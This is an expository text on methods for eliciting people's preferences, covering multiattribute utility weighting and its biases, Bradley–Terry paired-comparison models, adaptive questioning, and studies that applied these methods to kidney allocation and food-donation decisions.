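1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂)(1 + k·k₃u₃).

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utility functions for the individual attributes, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the weights from the standard gambles. If the weights add up to 1, the function is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, and k is the non-zero number above −1 that makes u equal 1 when every attribute is at its best.

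A case with two attributes shows what the multiplicative form is for. If each is utility independent of the other, then

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁u₂.

Suppose the surgeon cares about dependents mainly when the patient would live long enough to raise them. The gambles might give a score of 0.5 for a patient with 20 life-years and no dependents, but only 0.1 for one with four dependents and no life-years. These add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the product term. Four dependents then add 0.1 to the score of a patient who would gain no life-years from the transplant and 0.5 for one who would gain 20. An additive model would have to add the same amount in both cases. If the gamble weights add up to more than 1, the product term is negative, and doing well on one attribute makes the other matter less.

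Both forms need only one function and one weight per attribute, so Keeney considered them the practical choices for about four or more attributes. He also thought they could be good approximations when the conditions don't hold exactly. For his doctoral thesis, he questioned the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that was out of stock and the percentage of blood that went out of date. He confirmed utility independence with her and built a function that he thought represented her preferences reasonably well.

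### Changing the range without changing the weights

Suppose the hospital now restricts the choice to patients who would gain between 5 and 12 life-years. The analyst rescales life-years so that 5 scores 0 and 12 scores 1. The surgeon still feels that life-years matter twice as much as waiting or dependents, and so does not change the weights.

| Life-year range | Weights (life-years, waiting, dependents) | Patient A | Patient B |
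|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5–12, weights unchanged | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 5–12, weights rescaled | 0.26, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

A now ranks first, although neither the patients nor the surgeon's values have changed. The mistake is keeping the weight at 0.5 when the range it covers has shrunk from 20 life-years to 7. The correction is to multiply that weight by the new range over the old one, which gives 0.5 × 7/20 = 0.175, and then divide all three weights by their new total of 0.675. With the corrected weights, B ranks first again.

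When an attribute's range changes, people tend to adjust its weight less than utility theory requires, which psychologists call range insensitivity. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found this bias when they varied the ranges in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. It was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated them as ratios. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range, while swing weights and trade-off weights changed, but not enough.

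The results are easier to compare using an index from von Nitzsch and Weber, which is 0 if people don't adjust at all and 1 if they adjust fully. In a literature review, *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports an average of 0.34 for von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments. Fischer's figures were 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. In the kidney example, the surgeon has to make about 57% of the required cut in the life-year weight before B wins again. If the index is read loosely as the share of the required cut that people make, an average participant in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments would give the kidney to the wrong patient, and one using Fischer's swing weights would only just choose the right one.

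This is probably because people treat importance as a property of the attribute itself. A statement like "Life-years matter twice as much as waiting" doesn't determine a model until someone specifies how many life-years and how much waiting are being compared.

Monat concludes that analysts should stop trying to correct this habit. He proposes that people set the ends of each scale from their own experience, at levels they consider terrible and excellent, and then use plain importance weights. He tested this on 42 students and staff, who chose between three cars that differed by at most $200 in price. With swing weights and scales based only on the three cars, the car he considered clearly best still came first for 41 of the 42. However, six ranked the worst car above the second best, which cost $100 more but was better or equal on everything else, while nobody did so with his method.

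Fixing the range in advance is sensible, especially for a model that will rank patients nobody has seen yet. The case for returning to importance weights is weaker. Monat's participants put the "terrible" price anywhere from $22,000 to $60,000. They set importance weights without comparing their own price range with their ranges for the other attributes, so their weights are as ambiguous as the surgeon's. An analyst can fix a wide range and still ask for swing weights on it.

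### No method wins on every test

*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991) compared four ways of weighting attributes: ratio judgments of importance, swing weighting, trade-offs and "pricing out", which asks how much money a change in each attribute is worth. The 200 participants weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. Trade-off answers were the least consistent with one another. Pricing out gave weights unlike those from the other methods, but they were the closest to weights given earlier by managers at the Department of Energy. Ratio and swing weights were fairly consistent but matched the managers' weights poorly.

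Borcherding and colleagues count agreement with the managers as external validity, though it has the same weakness as any comparison with a second expert's judgment. Fischer found that answers to trade-off questions adjusted best to changes in range, but in Borcherding and colleagues' study those answers were the least consistent, perhaps because making two options exactly equal is harder than handing out points.

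*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models* (1982) compared regression on people's overall ratings with Keeney and Raiffa's trade-offs and three other approaches. On average, equal weighting predicted clearly worse than the other four, which did about equally well, so predictive accuracy gives little basis for choosing among those four. In Dawes's results, by contrast, equal weights beat the models of judges at predicting outcomes.

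### Objectives that people leave out

All of these methods take the list of objectives as given. If the surgeon forgets to list dependents and still gives life-years twice as much weight as waiting, A scores higher, 0.47 to 0.43.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied how often people forget things that matter to them. In their first study, MBA students wrote down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28 and marked those that matched something they had written. The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had named only 6.0 of them. They also ranked their ten most important objectives. In their original lists, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

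Students might have ranked their own ideas higher to look competent. So in the second study, 70 executive MBA students did the ranking about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas were theirs. Of these students, 79% had missed one of their top five objectives and 35% had missed the most important one. In the third study, 28 students who were looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still named only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the named ones.

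Ticking a box is easy, so the master list may have inflated the number of relevant objectives. Bond and colleagues included a made-up objective, mentoring other employees, which students rated only 2.9. It appeared only at the rating stage, so we don't know how many made-up objectives students would have ticked. The list also has near-duplicates, such as "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". On the other hand, students were generous in matching what they had written to the list, which made their own lists look more complete. The exact proportion of objectives they missed is therefore uncertain, but the rankings are hard to dismiss because people had to choose what belonged at the top.

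In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested prompts on 295 MBA students who had first listed an average of 6.4 internship objectives each.

| Prompt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning that people usually list less than half, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
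| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

Students rated the added objectives as important as their original ones. The category headings added little to the effect of the warning, and the difference could be chance. Sample objectives didn't help at all. In a separate experiment, students who started with four examples later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The examples may have kept their attention on similar ideas.

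A longer list can also distort the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives with more detail got significantly more weight. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the weights came from overall judgments of options. One explanation, which Sun and colleagues attribute to Jacobi and Hobbs, is that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough from them. A surgeon who kept the weights equal would give waiting a third of the weight in the kidney model, but half if the analyst split it into time on the list and time on dialysis. An analyst who prompts for more objectives therefore has to merge the ones that overlap before asking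 for weights.

### Starting points

The analyst's own suggestions can also affect the answers. Sun and colleagues had 320 people in six European countries value apartments by monthly rent and commuting distance. For rent, participants named the midpoint at which a drop from €1,500 to that rent was as valuable as a further drop to €700. Before answering, one group compared the two drops with €1,340 and then €1,180 as the middle rent, while another group saw €860 and then €1,020. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, the average midpoint was 0.49 after the high suggestions and 0.42 after the low ones, a difference of €56 a month. For commuting, the midpoints were 0.45 and 0.40.

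People who got no suggestion put the midpoint at 0.43 for rent and 0.41 for commuting, close to where the low groups put it. So the high suggestions caused most of the distortion, possibly because the second low suggestion, €1,020, was already near the point people would have picked. Showing one low and one high suggestion brought the rent midpoint to 0.45 or 0.46, depending on the order.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the questionnaire showed everyone in a group the same two suggestions whatever they answered, whereas a real analyst would adjust the suggestions until the person was indifferent. But it may understate how difficult the method is, because Sun and colleagues dropped 84 of their 440 recruits for giving midpoints that were outside the range or all identical.

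### How much the analyst can catch

Decision analysts can reply that their method was meant to be a dialogue with the decision maker, not a questionnaire. Keeney wanted the analyst to verify the assumptions with the decision maker and check the answers for consistency. Borcherding and colleagues recommended careful interactive questioning to make trade-off answers more consistent. On this view, repeated questions from different angles would catch many of the errors seen in experiments.

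This is convincing for range errors. If the surgeon leaves the life-year weight at 0.5 on the narrow range, the model makes one life-year worth nearly three years of waiting, but the surgeon said in the earlier trade-off answer that it was worth one year. An analyst who asks the trade-off question again will find the contradiction, and the surgeon can correct the weight.

Consistency checks don't catch omissions, because a model that leaves out dependents can still be coherent. Repeated questioning helps if the analyst pushes for more. Four out of five students who were only asked to review their lists added nothing. Even with pushing, people can miss many of their objectives. Bond and colleagues gave 20 doctoral students a second attempt, with category headings, at listing their objectives for a dissertation topic, and the students still missed about 9 of the 22 they considered relevant.

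The standard check, which compares the two middle steps, did not detect anchoring. Sun and colleagues included it in their procedure, and the groups still differed. They explain that a starting point shifts all of a person's midpoints in the same direction, so the answers agree with one another.

A different kind of question did reveal an inconsistency. Before the midpoint questions, participants had adjusted one apartment until they judged it exactly as good as two others, both of which had to score 0.5. The finished models gave it an average of 0.59 in the high group and 0.52 in the low group. Even in the group that saw no suggestions, the average was 0.54, significantly above 0.5. Either the first answers or the midpoints were off, and the scores don't show which. An analyst who finds such a conflict has to ask the person to change one of the answers. The result will be consistent, but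 it may depend on which answer the analyst questions, particularly if people construct their preferences while answering, as some psychologists believe.

Choices between whole options provide a more independent check. In an early study that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem built utility functions for 20 US Air Force pilots, covering how safe it is to land with a given cloud ceiling, visibility and amount of fuel. Each pilot then chose the safer of two situations 40 times, and Yntema and Klem found that the choices matched the functions satisfactorily. Keswani and colleagues used 60 choices per session to estimate people's weights without asking for them, so a test like this takes two thirds as many.

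## Estimating preferences from choices between pairs

Most people can say which of two patients should get a kidney, though few can say exactly how many life-years would offset ten years of waiting. From enough of these choices, a computer can estimate how much weight people give to factors such as life-years and waiting time.

Market researchers have used this method, which they call conjoint analysis, since the 1970s. They describe imaginary products by a few attributes, ask people to rank, rate or choose between them, and estimate how much each attribute adds to a product's appeal. Surveys that ask only for choices are also called discrete-choice experiments, and researchers also run them in health care and transport. Developers of language models fit the same sort of model to people's choices between two answers.

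### From hidden scores to choice probabilities

The usual response model is a random utility model, which assumes that every option has a hidden score, that a random error is added each time the person considers the option, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in the 1920s for judgments of physical sensations. As *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) recounts, economists adopted it once they began to treat choices as partly random, and they interpreted the strength of the sensation as utility.

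The patients' scores are s_A and s_B, and the errors are e_A and e_B. The surgeon picks A when s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B, which means that e_B − e_A is less than the score difference d = s_A − s_B. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Thurstone used the normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

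To derive it, suppose A's error happens to be x. A then wins if B's error is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). Averaging this over all values of x, using the Gumbel density e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)) and substituting t = e^(−x), gives

P(A chosen) = ∫ exp(−t·(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where t runs from 0 to infinity. This is the logistic curve. A score difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

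Suppose the surgeon's weights are 0.1 per life-year, 0.1 per year of waiting and 0.25 per dependent. Patient A scores 1.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.4 and patient B scores 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8. The difference is −0.4, so the surgeon picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40% of the time.

The Gumbel distribution is used partly because it gives a simple formula. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) also give a psychological reason from 1967. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its error will be roughly normal, but if it is the strongest of them, its error will usually be close to Gumbel. They also report that models with normal and Gumbel errors usually fit data almost equally well.

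Another of their routes does without errors altogether. It starts from the requirement that odds multiply, so that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Pick any patient R as a reference and define each patient's score as the logarithm of the odds of beating R. The odds of A beating B must then be the odds of A beating R divided by the odds of B beating R. Taking logarithms turns this into s_A − s_B, which is the Bradley–Terry model again. (Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.)

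### What the formula assumes

Giving each option a single score rules out cycles. If the surgeon usually prefers A to B and B to C, the model requires an even stronger preference for A over C. If people choose A over B 63% of the time and B over C 58% of the time, the multiplication rule implies that they should choose A over C 70% of the time. If the observed rate is far from 70%, no set of scores fits the choices.

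When the model is extended to larger sets, it requires that the odds between any two options not depend on which others are available. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* identifies this property, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, as a particular concern. Suppose a third patient joins who is identical to B. The model keeps the odds between A and B at 40 to 60 and gives the new patient the same chance as B, so A's chance falls from 40% to 25%. A surgeon who leans towards patients like B would more plausibly leave A's chance at 40% and divide the remaining 60% between the two identical patients.

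The model also assumes that errors depend only on the difference in scores, which is harder to defend. Suppose two patients are alike except that one would gain four more life-years. The difference is again 0.4, so the model predicts that the surgeon will give the kidney to the patient who gains less 40% of the time, though hardly anyone would do that. Choosing between A and B is difficult because their advantages conflict. In the repeated kidney survey described earlier, people changed their answers more often when more attributes conflicted.

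The weights have no fixed unit either, because the model scales them relative to the size of the errors. If a second surgeon made the same trade-offs but with errors twice as large, the fitted weights would be half the size, and this surgeon would pick A 45% of the time. We can therefore compare the ratios between weights from one person to another, but not the weights themselves. Pooling people's answers adds another ambiguity, because a 40% share for A could mean that every surgeon sometimes picks A, or that two in five always do and the rest never do.

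### Fitting the weights

Each recorded choice is evidence for the weights that made it more probable. The weights above give the surgeon a 60% probability of picking B, and setting the weight on dependents to zero lowers that to 48%, so picking B is only slight evidence for the first set of weights over the second. But the probabilities of successive answers multiply. Ten answers that each favored the first set by this margin would be about ten times as probable under it as under the second.

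The method fails for a perfectly consistent person. If the surgeon always picks the patient with the higher weighted sum, every recorded choice becomes more probable each time all the weights are doubled, so no finite set of weights fits best. Analysts deal with this by penalising large weights or by starting from a prior belief about their size.

### Choosing the next question

Analysts often pick survey pairs at random, but they can save respondents' time by using the answers so far to choose the next pair. Two common criteria for that choice are expected information gain and worst-case regret.

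Suppose the analyst is sure of the weights on life-years and waiting, and thinks the weight on dependents is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0. For each possible question, the computer works out how likely each answer would be under either weight. The entropy of an answer with probability p,

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

measures how unpredictable it is. The expected information gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average of the entropies under each weight.

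| Question | Chance of first answer if the weight is 0.25 | Chance if the weight is 0 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A or patient B? | 40% | 52% | 0.011 |
| Four dependents or none, otherwise alike? | 73% | 50% | 0.041 |
| Either of two identical patients? | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Determining the weight with certainty would provide 1 bit of information. The second question is the most informative of the three. If the surgeon picks the patient with dependents, the probability that the weight is 0.25 rises from 50% to 59%. Nobody can predict the answer to the third question, but the analyst learns nothing from it, so it isn't enough to choose the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

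Worst-case regret instead starts from the decision. Suppose the weight on dependents, w, could be anything from 0 to 0.25. Patient A's lead over B is 0.1 − 2w. At worst, giving the kidney to A is 0.4 worse than giving it to B, if w is 0.25, and giving it to B is 0.1 worse than giving it to A, if w is 0. The cautious choice is therefore B. The best next question is the one that would most reduce this worst case. The analyst could ask the surgeon to choose between a patient with one more life-year and a patient with two more dependents. The answer shows whether 2w is more than 0.1, and therefore which of A and B scores higher, so either answer reduces the regret to zero.

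The regret method requires no more questions once the decision is safe, even if the weights are still uncertain. But this simple form assumes every answer is correct, so one mistake by the surgeon can permanently rule out the true weight.

### Adaptive questions about moral choices

Adaptive methods use earlier answers to choose later questions, which could backfire if people are still making up their minds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people. Each simulated person had known weights on between 3 and 15 attributes and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers then used the fitted model to predict choices in 1,000 new pairs. One adaptive method chose questions to maximise information gain. Another chose the pair for which the current model's prediction was closest to 50–50.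 The baseline picked pairs at random.

Both adaptive methods beat random questions while the weights stayed fixed. Keswani and colleagues then made the simulated people change their weights partway through, for example by ignoring every attribute except the most important one. With five attributes and a change after 10 questions, the information-gain method was beating random questions again within about 10 more questions. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse.

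The information-gain method's advantage also depended on the source of inconsistency. It persisted even with a lot of noise when the error was added after the person had weighed the patients, as in a random utility model, but almost disappeared when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. It also shrank when the simulated people used attributes that the model lacked or followed if-then rules that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

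These simulations show how adaptive questioning can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, whose weights may not shift so abruptly. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, which helps only if the designer has some idea of when people's weights stabilize. A simpler precaution is to include some randomly chosen pairs, which also test the finished model more fairly than adaptively chosen ones do.

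### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the standard algorithm then picks one arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues used the public's judgments to break these ties.

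The researchers first asked 100 people online which attributes a kidney policy should or should not consider. Age got 80 mentions in favor (the instructions had used it as an example), health-related behavior such as drinking got 53, and general health got 44. They used these three attributes and left out dependents, which got 18. Giving each attribute two levels produced eight patient profiles: aged 30 or 70, a rare or heavy drinker, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs.

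The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the old patient with cancer who drank heavily won 6%. Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's answers and fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each profile, on a scale where the chance of A beating B is A's score divided by the sum of the two. (These scores are e^s in the earlier notation.) The top profile got 1, the next got 0.24 and the last got 0.003. The ratio of two scores reflects how reliably people chose one profile over the other. Freedman and colleagues cautioned that it doesn't make saving the top patient more than four times as important as saving the next.

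The survey also had not asked whether two favored patients should outweigh three others. So the adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score from those that reach that number. In 20 simulations of five years each, it matched about 62% of patients, the same as the standard algorithm. But it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, whereas the standard algorithm matched all eight profiles at about the same rate. The difference mainly affected patient-donor pairs with hard-to-match combinations of blood types.

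Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results hardly changed. Only the ranking mattered for breaking ties. Because everyone had judged every pair, counting wins would have produced the same ranking, so this application was a weak test of the Bradley–Terry model. A system that had to weigh one favored patient against two others would depend on the sizes of the scores, which are much harder to interpret.

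The study was a proof of concept, and Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using its weights in a real exchange.

### Models that people could inspect

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, instead fitted a separate model to each person and asked whether that person accepted it. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The 23 participants were staff members, volunteers, donors and recipients.

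Each participant first chose one recipient from each of 40 to 50 random pairs, with recipients described by eight attributes such as travel time, local poverty rate and time since the last donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, assuming normally distributed errors as in Thurstone's model. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model. The 15 then saw graphs of their two models, without being told which was which, and every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten picked the fitted model as the better representation of their beliefs, and five picked their own rules.

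Among the 14 people with results for both methods, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of choices on 50 new pairs, and the written rules predicted 78%. Some individual results were far from these averages. For one volunteer, the fitted model predicted 56% of choices, barely above chance, while the written rules predicted 80%. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted models, because many participants retrained them after writing their rules, so the models reflected the participants' latest thinking.

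The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. One recipient chose the written rules, even though they predicted only 76% of the recipient's choices against 90% for the fitted model, on the grounds that policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions. A staff member chose the fitted model. Her rules stressed income and poverty, but comparing pairs had made her think about travel time and daily operations, which she decided mattered most in practice. A volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favored large organisations and sometimes small ones, and concluded that size shouldn't count at all. So building a model can change the judgments it is meant to record, which is a problem for prediction but can help people form rules they endorse.

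Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations, with the individual models voting on each, to see where the food would have gone. On an inequality index where 0 means equal shares and 100 means that one organisation gets everything, the dispatchers' allocation scored 68 and the models' scored 42. The models also chose recipients in poorer neighborhoods (a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for the dispatchers) and slightly shorter trips (a median of 5.5 miles, compared with 6.15). Random allocation would have been more equal, at 32, so the models' main contribution was to direct food towards need without lengthening the trips. The replay included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and the researchers planned a trial in daily operations next.

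### Later work

Both projects have had successors. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addressed the disagreement between people that pooled scores hide. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues interviewed 25 shift workers while the workers used rankings and paired comparisons to enter their work preferences into a scheduling tool.

More recent research examines the response model itself. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that learn how each person simplifies attributes, for example by treating dependents as a yes-or-no question, and then combine the attributes with a rule such as Bradley–Terry. These models predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier ones. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits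 of Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of a broader account in which a person may hold several conflicting priorities. They require that what a person wants in one situation never depends on what happens in the others, and that any indecision shows up only as random error.

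## What forced choices leave out

Most of the surveys described so far recorded only which option people picked. That is enough if people weigh the attributes roughly as the model does, if they have a preference to report, and if what they want in one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others. When one of these conditions fails, collecting more answers of the same kind may not reveal it.

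### Thresholds, tallies and exceptions

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes in detail how people make such choices, based on 2024 interviews with 20 members of the US public. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three choices, each between two patients.

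Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise avoided counting every unit of an attribute equally. Several ignored small differences, including one who set aside a two-year gap in waiting time and decided on the five-year gap in life expectancy. Four gave each patient points. Eight settled a hard case on one attribute, though not always the same one. In the same comparison, one participant chose the patient who would live longer and another chose the patient who had waited longer. Participants also made exceptions, such as one who valued waiting time but said that somebody with a year to live had to come before somebody who had waited ten years.

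A weighted sum represents a threshold poorly. Suppose the surgeon gives a patient 1 point, on the Bradley–Terry scale, for having any dependents and nothing more for further dependents. An analyst collects equal numbers of choices between patients with one dependent versus none, two versus one, and two versus none, all otherwise alike. The best-fitting weight is about 0.49 per dependent. The model then predicts that the surgeon will pick the patient with more dependents 62% of the time in each of the first two comparisons, but the true figures are 73% and 50%. Its prediction for the third is about right.

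These accounts may not be accurate. The reasons people give can differ from what moves their choices, as with the doctors who overrated some attributes, and three comparisons per person are too few to check whether they do. The researchers also picked two of the three comparisons because earlier respondents had found them difficult. When everything important favored one patient, people decided quickly, and a weighted sum would have given the same answer.

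### Editing attributes before adding them up

Cousins and colleagues designed their model, which edits each attribute by a learned rule before combining the results, for people who simplify in these ways. They derive it from axioms about H(x, y), the probability that the person chooses patient x over patient y:

- Complementarity: H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so the order of presentation doesn't matter.
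- Weak transitivity: H(x, z) is a continuous function of H(x, y) and H(y, z).
- Codomain span: for any patient x and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible patient whom x beats with that probability.
- Noninteractive compositionality: the effect of changing two attributes can be worked out from the effects of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms imply that H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y)), where h gives each patient a score and σ is an S-shaped curve. The fourth makes the score a sum of separate curves, one per attribute. If σ is the logistic curve and all the attribute curves are straight lines, the result is the familiar weighted sum. A fifth axiom, which can replace the fourth, lets the curves depend on certain "context" attributes, so that life-years, for example, could count differently for patients with and without dependents.

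Cousins and colleagues fitted the model to each of 55 people in two kidney studies, and to five simulated decision makers who followed rules taken from the interviews. It predicted held-out choices with 90% accuracy in both studies and 89% in the simulations. A weighted sum scored 90%, 89% and 85% in the two studies and the simulations, respectively, and a neural network scored 89%, 86% and 87%. Decision trees, which are made of if-then rules, were the least accurate of these, at 83%, 79% and 82%.

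For real people, the model was barely more accurate than a weighted sum, so the case for it rests more on its curves. In the curves fitted to one participant, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and life-years counted only if the patient had no dependents. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the weighted sum 76%, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests. The evidence is better for the simulated decision makers, because their rules are known. One of them gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and the fitted curve rose at about six years. It is harder to tell whether the curves fitted to real people describe their reasoning.

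The axioms also leave out some of the rules that people described. One interviewee put life-years first and looked at dependents only if the life-years were close. Suppose "close" means a gap of three years or less, and take three patients:

- P would gain 10 life-years and has two dependents.
- Q would gain 12 and has one.
- R would gain 14 and has none.

P beats Q and Q beats R on dependents, but R beats P on life-years because R's lead there is four years. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, however the model edits the attributes.

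### When people would rather not choose

In all of these studies, people had to pick a patient. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when they don't have to. Two groups answered 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin".

The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, the patient most people favored in 581, and the other patient in 74. In the first group, which had to choose a patient, the favored patient got 83% of the choices (751 of 900). That share would have been about 77% if undecided people had picked at random. Dropping the coin flips from the second group's answers gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the favored patient about 71%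 of the time when they had to choose.

Undecided people may still lean one way, and a forced answer can make that lean look like a firm judgment. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to pick, but most preferred to flip a coin when given that option. A model fitted to the forced answers would infer a strong preference from their consistency, even though most of these people didn't think one drink should decide who gets the kidney.

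People can have different reasons for not choosing, and McElfresh and colleagues wrote a model for each. Every possible answer gets a score, and the chance that a person gives that answer is proportional to e raised to its score. In the table, u_A and u_B are the patients' utilities and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person.

| Reason for indecision | Score for choosing A | Score for not deciding |
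|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | u_A − u_B | λ |
| The patients are too different | u_A − u_B | 2 × (size of the gap) − λ |
| Neither patient is good enough | u_A | λ |
| Both patients are good | u_A | 2 × (the lower utility) − λ |
| Neither patient is better on everything | A's smallest lead on any attribute | λ |

In the previous section, the surgeon's scores were 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B. If λ is 0.5, the surgeon in the "too similar" model chooses A 18% of the time, B 39% of the time and declines to decide 43% of the time. If the patients' scores were 3 points apart, the surgeon would decline only 8% of the time.

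In a second study, two groups of 132 people each made 40 choices. No single reason for indecision accounted for all of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. The "too similar" model fitted best for 29 of them, the "both are good" model for 22, and the standard model for only five. A neural network fitted best for 30 but did badly for many of the rest.

Two of the indecision models also predicted forced answers better than the standard one, but this may be an artefact of the fitting procedure, which limited every weight to between −1 and 1. In the "too similar" and "too different" models, choosing A scores u_A − u_B and choosing B scores u_B − u_A, so the gap between the scores is twice the gap between the utilities. This lets those models represent people whose choices are more consistent, within the same limits on the weights. The "not good enough" and "both are good" models lack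 this doubling, and they predicted forced answers about as well as the standard model. The result for people who had the coin option is more reliable, because "both are good" did well there without the doubling.

Someone may choose a coin flip because they believe a lottery is the fair way to decide which of two patients gets a kidney they both need. Counting that answer as missing data, or as half a vote for each patient, would misdescribe what the person wants.

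### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si explain indecision by supposing that a person holds several priorities, each with a weight, and adds up the evidence for each of two patients separately. If the combined total is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but neither patient has a big enough share of it, the person is torn.

Suppose the surgeon weights life-years at 0.5, and waiting time and dependents at 0.25 each, as in the swing-weighting example. Suppose also that the surgeon cares about the choice only if the total evidence is at least 0.05, and decides only if one option leads by at least 40% of that total.

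| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Total | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B or patient A | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.1 | Torn |
| Four more life-years, otherwise alike | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Prefers the first |
| One more life-year, otherwise alike | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Indifferent |

The lead is the same in the first two rows, so a Bradley–Terry model would predict the same odds for both. But in the model used here, the surgeon is torn over the first pair and finds the second easy.

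Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews. They counted hedging, going back and forth, self-correction, statements that the choice was hard, and discomfort at having to choose. Eighteen participants showed at least one of these signs, and eight did so in at least two of their three comparisons. The cases were deliberately difficult, so indecision was probably more common than it is in ordinary surveys.

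Flanigan and Si estimated how much is lost by forcing an answer by simulating people with known weights on five attributes. An adaptive procedure learned the weights from forced comparisons, assuming the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed that model except when they were torn or indifferent, when they used one of the shortcuts below. Losses are given as shares of the gap in value between the best and worst available choices.

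| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important attribute that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

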